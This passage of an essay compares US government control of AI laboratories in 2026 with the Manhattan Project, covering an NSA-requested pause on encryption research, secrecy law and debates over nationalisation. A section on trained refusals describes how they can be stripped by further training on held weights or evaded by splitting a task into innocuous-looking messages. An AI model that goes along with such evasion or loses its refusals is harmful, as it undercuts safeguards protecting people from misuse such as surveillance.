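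On 8 December, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency was disputing these accounts. The NSA could have asked three companies to avoid one branch of mathematics without slowing AI in general, so its reply doesn't settle whether it made the request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most informative remark on the record. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said the government had rightly claimed the decision about how such work was done and "who sees what when". He did not confirm a pause in the remarks that Geo News quotes. Still, the NSA probably made the request, since several news organisations reported it and an executive defended the government's right to decide.

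Some doubt that a pause would do any good. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to share some of this doubt, citing in their statement the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

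The better argument for a pause is that it could be short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027. Once banks and government agencies have done the same, a flaw in the old mathematics will matter much less, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still use it to read them. This is a stronger argument for delaying publication than for stopping the research, because defenders also need to know which systems to replace first.

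### How close is this to Restricted Data?

No statute makes an AI laboratory's findings secret from the moment they are produced. Restricted Data, the category Congress created for atomic information in 1946, differs from the present arrangement for AI in almost every respect.

| | Restricted Data | AI findings about encryption, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the restriction | An Act of Congress | The companies' own policies and a reported request from the NSA |
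| When secrecy begins | As soon as the information exists | When a company decides to withhold a finding |
| Whom it covers | Everyone, on the government's reading | The companies that agree |
| Who may see it | People with a clearance | People the company chooses; the NSA is considering clearances |
| Duty to report | Inventors had to report anything useful in atomic weapons | The companies reported by choice; the NSA is considering a first look |
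| Who approves release | The AEC, and now the Energy Department | The companies, in consultation with officials |
| Penalty for disclosure | Prison, up to life | No special criminal penalty |

The most important difference is whom the rules cover. The rules on Restricted Data can bind outsiders, but a university mathematician who found the same weaknesses as Anthropic could publish them, unless she had used classified material or promised not to. A foreign laboratory could publish them too.

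The proposed rules would narrow the gap, because clearances and a first look for the government were both features of the 1946 Act. According to Reuters, the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A clearance rule would be its most stringent restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs. The rule would also exclude many of the researchers, because American laboratories employ experts from around the world. One source told Reuters that officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be unable to read it.

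It isn't clear what law would let officials do that. The usual classification rules are far narrower than the Atomic Energy Act, and President Carter's 1978 version covered private research only if it used official secrets or the government had a stake in it. A laboratory that hired cleared staff to do the work under an NSA contract might well meet that test, but one that worked alone with its own money probably would not. The government could try export controls again, which worked quickly in June. But they restrict who receives a technology, and using them to stop a company's American staff from doing mathematics would be a much larger step.

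If an AI model worked out a new principle of nuclear weapon design, the finding would be born secret under existing law, because the Atomic Energy Act covers such information whatever its source. The legal doubts that the *Progressive* case left open would apply here too.

### What exists short of nationalization?

None of these measures gave the government ownership of a laboratory or of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Soghoian described the NSA's plans as "nationalising" research on encryption, but the companies would still own their results and would lose some of their freedom to use them. The export controls had a similar effect in June, when Anthropic still owned its two models but could not sell them for nearly three weeks.

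The government has come closer to taking a financial share from a company that supplies the laboratories. In July 2025 Trump let Nvidia resume sales of an AI chip to China on condition that the government got a share of the revenue. The arrangement gave it no ownership of the chips or the company.

The government can also still issue secrecy orders like those that covered the Manhattan Project's patent applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) counts about 11,200 wartime orders across all fields, including radar and cryptography. The Patent Office lifted nearly all of them in November 1945, but Bush's OSRD kept the fission patents sealed. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

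Congress made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers private inventors as well as government contractors. When a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and bar the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad without permission. Someone who disobeys can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The wartime orders had no expiry date and inventors couldn't appeal them. Under the 1951 Act, an order lasts one year, though the agency can renew it, and the inventor can appeal.

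The Patent Office issued 1,171 new secrecy orders between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications, compared with one in 25 during the Second World War. Gross's study of the wartime orders suggests how heavier use might affect an industry. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and some stopped patenting for a time. Later inventors built less on patents that had stayed secret for long periods. But the orders did keep sensitive technology out of view, and new technical terms from the secret patents seldom appeared in print until after the war.

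The Act would be poorly suited to a frontier AI laboratory, because a secrecy order depends on a patent application, and a company can keep its model weights and training methods secret without filing one. No one can patent a mathematical weakness, although a company might apply to patent a machine or process that exploits it. Gross notes that companies may avoid patents to escape secrecy orders. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending the orders to protect "economic security", and firms and lawyers' groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it away from the patent system. A law extending them this way could cover many more AI inventions, but only those for which companies chose to seek patents.

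## Where does the comparison with AI laboratories fail, and where does it hold?

In 2026 the US government limited what AI companies could sell and release, but the companies still owned their models. Some people expect them to lose control of those models, much as the physicists lost control of the bomb. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (Fortune, 2025). That month he told an interviewer that once the Manhattan Project's scientists had built their weapon, "the bomb was shipped away and it was out of their hands" (quoted in Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern*, 2026).

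### The case for the analogy

*IV. The Project*, the chapter on government control in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, mainly predicts a government AI project by about 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected companies to be close to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, before 2030. He thought superintelligence would decide wars, and that no government would leave it to a start-up. He expected officials to be slow to see this, as they were with uranium, until something frightening, such as an AI system breaking into critical infrastructure, convinced them all at once.

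He didn't think this required outright nationalization. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. The Defense Department might work with the venture as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that a company's chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that no private firm could stop Chinese spies from copying a model's weights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that people at the laboratories had enormous power over the next couple of years, "and that power is depreciating".

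Officials have used the comparison too. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect such a programme, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

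Other writers use the analogy to argue about who ought to decide. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that the United States would have an incentive to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026). Thompson also pointed out that Americans elect their government and do not elect Anthropic's managers, according to Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*

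Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagines Oppenheimer in 1945 running a private company that has just tested a bomb. Truman wants to buy two. The company offers either a demonstration over an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population centre, and keeps a stock of unrestricted bombs for itself. Torenberg admits the right answer isn't obvious, but says anyone who objects to the government deciding must explain who else should.

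The comparison fails in one respect because Truman had only one source for an atomic bomb, whereas the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused. The military lost a supplier it liked, and possibly some capability, but it still had access to advanced AI.

Whether or not AI resembles an explosive, the analogy requires that its builders are free mainly because the government doesn't yet see the technology as decisive, and that the government eventually will. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina reject most of the comparison but accept this part, writing that technical specialists' views on how to use a technology "often hold little sway" with those who decide.

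### What do the critics say?

Gibbons points out that only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, while the heads of AI companies decide when to release a model. With a model, the harm comes later, from people who misuse it. She quotes two experts who say nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a powerful capability to the public. But she thinks the analogy still shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

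Her point also counts against Aschenbrenner's solution, because a government chain of command also has one person at the top. Dwarkesh Patel, his interviewer, said he would worry about Donald Trump having superintelligence just as he would about a chief executive. Aschenbrenner replied that Congress, the courts and the duty of generals to refuse unlawful orders had held for over 200 years. But in a footnote to his chapter, he concedes that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials next time.

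In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) argues that the real difference is "political economy". He contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with an industry that runs on private fortunes and risky debt. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. In the newspaper column that the essay draws on, Tooze (2026) adds that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their own businesses. Franck's committee could recommend holding back the bomb without losing money, but an AI laboratory's owners would lose money by holding back their technology.

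The objection about cost is weaker than it was. Around 2019, Martin and Halina wrote that no AI programme came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in modern money. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, writes that laboratories now have commitments to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. Martin and Halina also objected that the bomb's builders started from well-understood physics and had a clearly defined problem, and this objection has held up better. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, says that there is still no recipe for a leading model, and that experiments there sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. It would therefore be harder to hand another organisation the job of making next year's best model than it was for the Army to give DuPont a reactor to build.

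*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy usually point out that AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed mainly by private firms. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences are also useful for studying builders' authority, since each may strengthen or weaken their say over how the technology is used.

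### Who pays, who owns and who competes?

Ownership gives AI companies, but not most of their researchers, powers the physicists never had. Anthropic could sell its product on conditions and sue when the government punished it. But engineers in the industry normally assign their inventions to their employer, as Met Lab staff had to assign theirs to the government. A researcher who disagrees with both the company and the Pentagon is in roughly Szilard's position, with the important advantage that she can resign and work for a competitor.

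A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* thinks Los Alamos could not have used a bomb to coerce Truman, because the laboratory had no bombers, did not control its supply of enriched uranium, and had Army guards. AI laboratories may own their models, but they too depend on others, for much of their chips, electricity and data centres. A government could, jhallard suggests, press chip suppliers and grid operators to serve cooperative companies first. This would weaken a laboratory that refused to cooperate, even if the government took none of its property.

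Three or four organisations can build the best AI models, by jhallard's count, and they overtake one another within weeks. A government can therefore replace a company that refuses, which weakens each refusal. But it can't control the field by controlling one company, as the Army could once it had taken over the research contracts. Aschenbrenner's merger of laboratories would remove this difference. Patel doubted that combining teams with different methods would speed anything up. When Aschenbrenner cited Google's untidy but successful merger of its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, Patel pointed out that both already belonged to the same company.

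Competitors abroad limit what a government can gain from taking control. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but in early 2026 jhallard put the American lead over Chinese AI laboratories at about seven months. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, wrote that it was already too late for governments to monopolise the technology. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a government that accepts a somewhat weaker model doesn't need a laboratory's permission. Foreign competition also gives officials the argument that persuaded Szilard to seek a bomb in 1939, that a dangerous rival might develop the technology first.

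### One weapon or a general product?

The bomb had one customer and one purpose. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, so they can lose a military contract and stay in business. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats AI's general usefulness as a fundamental flaw in the nuclear analogy. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that AI may become "intelligence on tap", an ingredient that thousands of industries combine with their own tools. On this view, governments wouldn't need to own AI's producers to protect military secrets, and most military technologies have developed this way.

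Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, since private nuclear power followed the government's weapons. Boeing likewise built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. Patel objects that nuclear power arrived about a decade after the bomb, while AI's civilian uses arrive immediately. Patel has the better argument here. Hospitals and banks did not depend on uranium research when the Army took it over in 1942, but a government that took a leading AI model off the market would have to deal with its customers.

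### Secrecy, release and the freedom to leave

Public release also gives AI researchers an audience that can try a model and judge their warnings about it. This puts them closer to the atomic scientists' position after Hiroshima than before it. The advantage is smaller for unreleased models and for findings kept confidential by agreement.

More secrecy might not achieve much. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that Soviet spying defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and that AI laboratories would leak key ideas even with security as tight as Los Alamos's. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* distinguishes between the general idea of the bomb and the details of building it. Secrecy about the idea didn't prevent an arms race, but stolen details, including the implosion method, probably saved the Soviet Union two years, by the historian Richard Rhodes's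 estimate. A government might accept the drawbacks of secrecy to delay a rival by two years.

Aschenbrenner expects working life at the laboratories to change, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and "reduced freedom to leave". At present, AI researchers have more freedom to leave than almost any physicist had in 1944. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard says a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Rotblat had no other bomb project to join when he left Los Alamos, while senior staff who left OpenAI over safety disagreements founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

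Patel asked whether researchers would join a government project. Aschenbrenner said they wouldn't today, but that many would once someone told them their work mattered to the survival of the free world. The history partly supports him, since hundreds of scientists stayed at Los Alamos after Germany was no longer a threat.

### What would a government still need from the builders?

In August 1945 the Army needed very little from the scientists who had objected. A team from Los Alamos assembled the bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian, and that work did not depend on Szilard or Franck. If all seventy signers of the Chicago petition had resigned on 1 August, the attacks would still have gone ahead.

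jhallard argues that a government that forces a laboratory to hand over a model gets "a depreciating asset". Aschenbrenner used nearly the same word about the laboratories' power. In jhallard's view, competitors would have something better within three months, and within a year hobbyists might be running better models at home. To keep up, the government would need the next model, and for that it would need the researchers' willing effort.

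jhallard follows this through in an invented dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Employees stop working late and write memos to protect themselves. A compulsory change to the model takes twice as long as it should. Three or four important researchers leave, their teams have to reorganise, and investors start to worry that the government will take the company's technology. The government rescues the company with loan guarantees and adds its own rules, and ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind.

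This thought experiment shows how researchers could have leverage, not that they would use it. There is some evidence that money and authority can't easily replace a good team. Meta hired researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by jhallard's account it still hadn't caught up. The Chicago physicists, however, kept working despite their grievances, and after the war even scientists who had advised against the hydrogen bomb helped with it.

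The model also loses value only relative to newer models. Its weights don't wear out, so a government with a copy, enough computers and competent engineers could run it for years without its makers. An old model might be useless against a network that newer models defend, but adequate for sorting documents. jhallard accepts that the armed forces often prefer a reliable system to the newest one.

A government's need for updates gives the builders of an AI model some say over a long programme but very little over a single attack, because the government would not have to wait for the next version to carry out one short operation. The Army bombed Nagasaki fifteen days after it issued its order on 25 July 1945.

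Automation could reduce even the leverage researchers still have. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to do most of a laboratory's research eventually, and notes that a chief executive planning a coup would then no longer need the employees' cooperation. A government wouldn't need it either. A strike by researchers would matter much less if their models could carry on the work.

### Would trained refusals survive delivery?

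Nobody at Los Alamos could have built a bomb that would detect a city and not explode. AI developers can do something closer to this. After training a model on large amounts of text, they train it further on examples and on ratings of its answers so that it declines certain requests. That behaviour is part of the weights, so every copy has it, whereas someone who takes the weights can leave behind a separate filter that runs on the company's servers.

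The companies publish some of the rules for their models. The constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should never facilitate mass surveillance. Such rules could keep some of a builder's conditions in force after a model is delivered, which neither the Franck Report nor the petition could do for the bomb.

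In jhallard's story, the Pentagon gets a new Claude model under a contract without Anthropic's usual limits, but the model refuses some of the work. It won't sort what look like private emails and phone calls, because it can't rule out domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demands a version without the refusals. Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that the government can't compel a company to invent one. jhallard calls the law on this point murky and assumes that the government would eventually win.

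If the government had the weights, it might not need to win in court. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with a little further training. Doing this to a leading model without damaging it would take some skill, but far less than building one. A trained refusal is therefore a much stronger safeguard while the company keeps the weights on computers it controls. Once the government has its own copy, the refusal may only delay it.

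Users can also avoid a refusal by hiding the purpose of a task. Groves's workers couldn't object to a bomb they didn't know they were making, and a model that sees one message at a time, with a harmless explanation attached, may also lack the information it needs to object. Training the model to be more suspicious would make it refuse more legitimate work. A court has also already treated Anthropic's power to alter Claude as a security risk.

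The companies can change their rules, too. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

Governments could use the same technique for their own purposes. On the podcast, Aschenbrenner proposed training AI systems to obey the Constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. That would restrain an official who broke the law, but it wouldn't preserve any conditions the builders had added. It also wouldn't block a lawful order to attack a city, and the scientists of 1945 had objected to an order their government considered lawful.

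### How much protection does private ownership give?

Companies ran much of the Manhattan Project, so private management alone doesn't keep a technology free of government control. Tooze acknowledges that private contractors received much of the money America later spent on nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner notes that companies make components for these weapons but may never possess a finished one. By that standard, he says, his proposed AI project would be "unprecedentedly privatized". Unlike DuPont, an AI laboratory pays for its work and owns the result. Enough government funding could reduce that difference without anyone seizing a company.

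Private funding also gives limited protection against secrecy, since the government interprets the born-secret rule as covering privately funded work. Congress has passed no such rule for AI in general, but it could. The 1946 Act took ten months from Truman's request to his signature. Patel said policy people in Washington had told him nationalization was very hard. When he asked about superintelligence, they agreed the government probably would nationalize that.

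The heads of AI laboratories may not even resist the government. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed military use of the bomb and then accepted the May–Johnson bill, while many of their staff opposed both. A chief executive has stronger reasons than they had to stay on good terms with the government, including contracts, export licences and shareholders' interests. Sam Altman's defence of the government's say over code-breaking research also suggests that laboratory heads may accept government control. A company can therefore keep all its legal rights while its researchers have little say over how anyone uses their work.

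### Which differences could disappear quickly?

Some of the differences from 1945 depend on law, and others on bargaining power.

| Difference from 1945 | Law or bargaining power | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies own their models | Law | A new Act, or a sale or merger under pressure |
| Companies choose when to release models | Law | An export order, as in June 2026 |
| Researchers can join a competitor | Both | Security rules, or a merger of the laboratories |
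| Several laboratories compete | Bargaining power | A merger, or one company's long lead |
| Laboratories have many other customers | Bargaining power | Broad restrictions on sales |
| The government needs new models | Bargaining power | Automated research, or a task that an old model can do |
| Models can refuse | Bargaining power | Further training by whoever holds the weights |

Legal protection usually takes longer to remove, because Congress has to act and companies can sue. But the right to release a model is already an exception, since a single export order can suspend it.

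The two differences most particular to AI, that laboratories can keep updating their models and that the models can refuse requests, could disappear fastest. Both depend heavily on who holds the weights, and copying weights takes far less time than the Army needed to build Oak Ridge. The large civilian market is probably the most durable difference, since millions of people would notice if a government took over a product they use. But those customers have no particular reason to defend a laboratory's limits on military use as long as the product keeps working for them.
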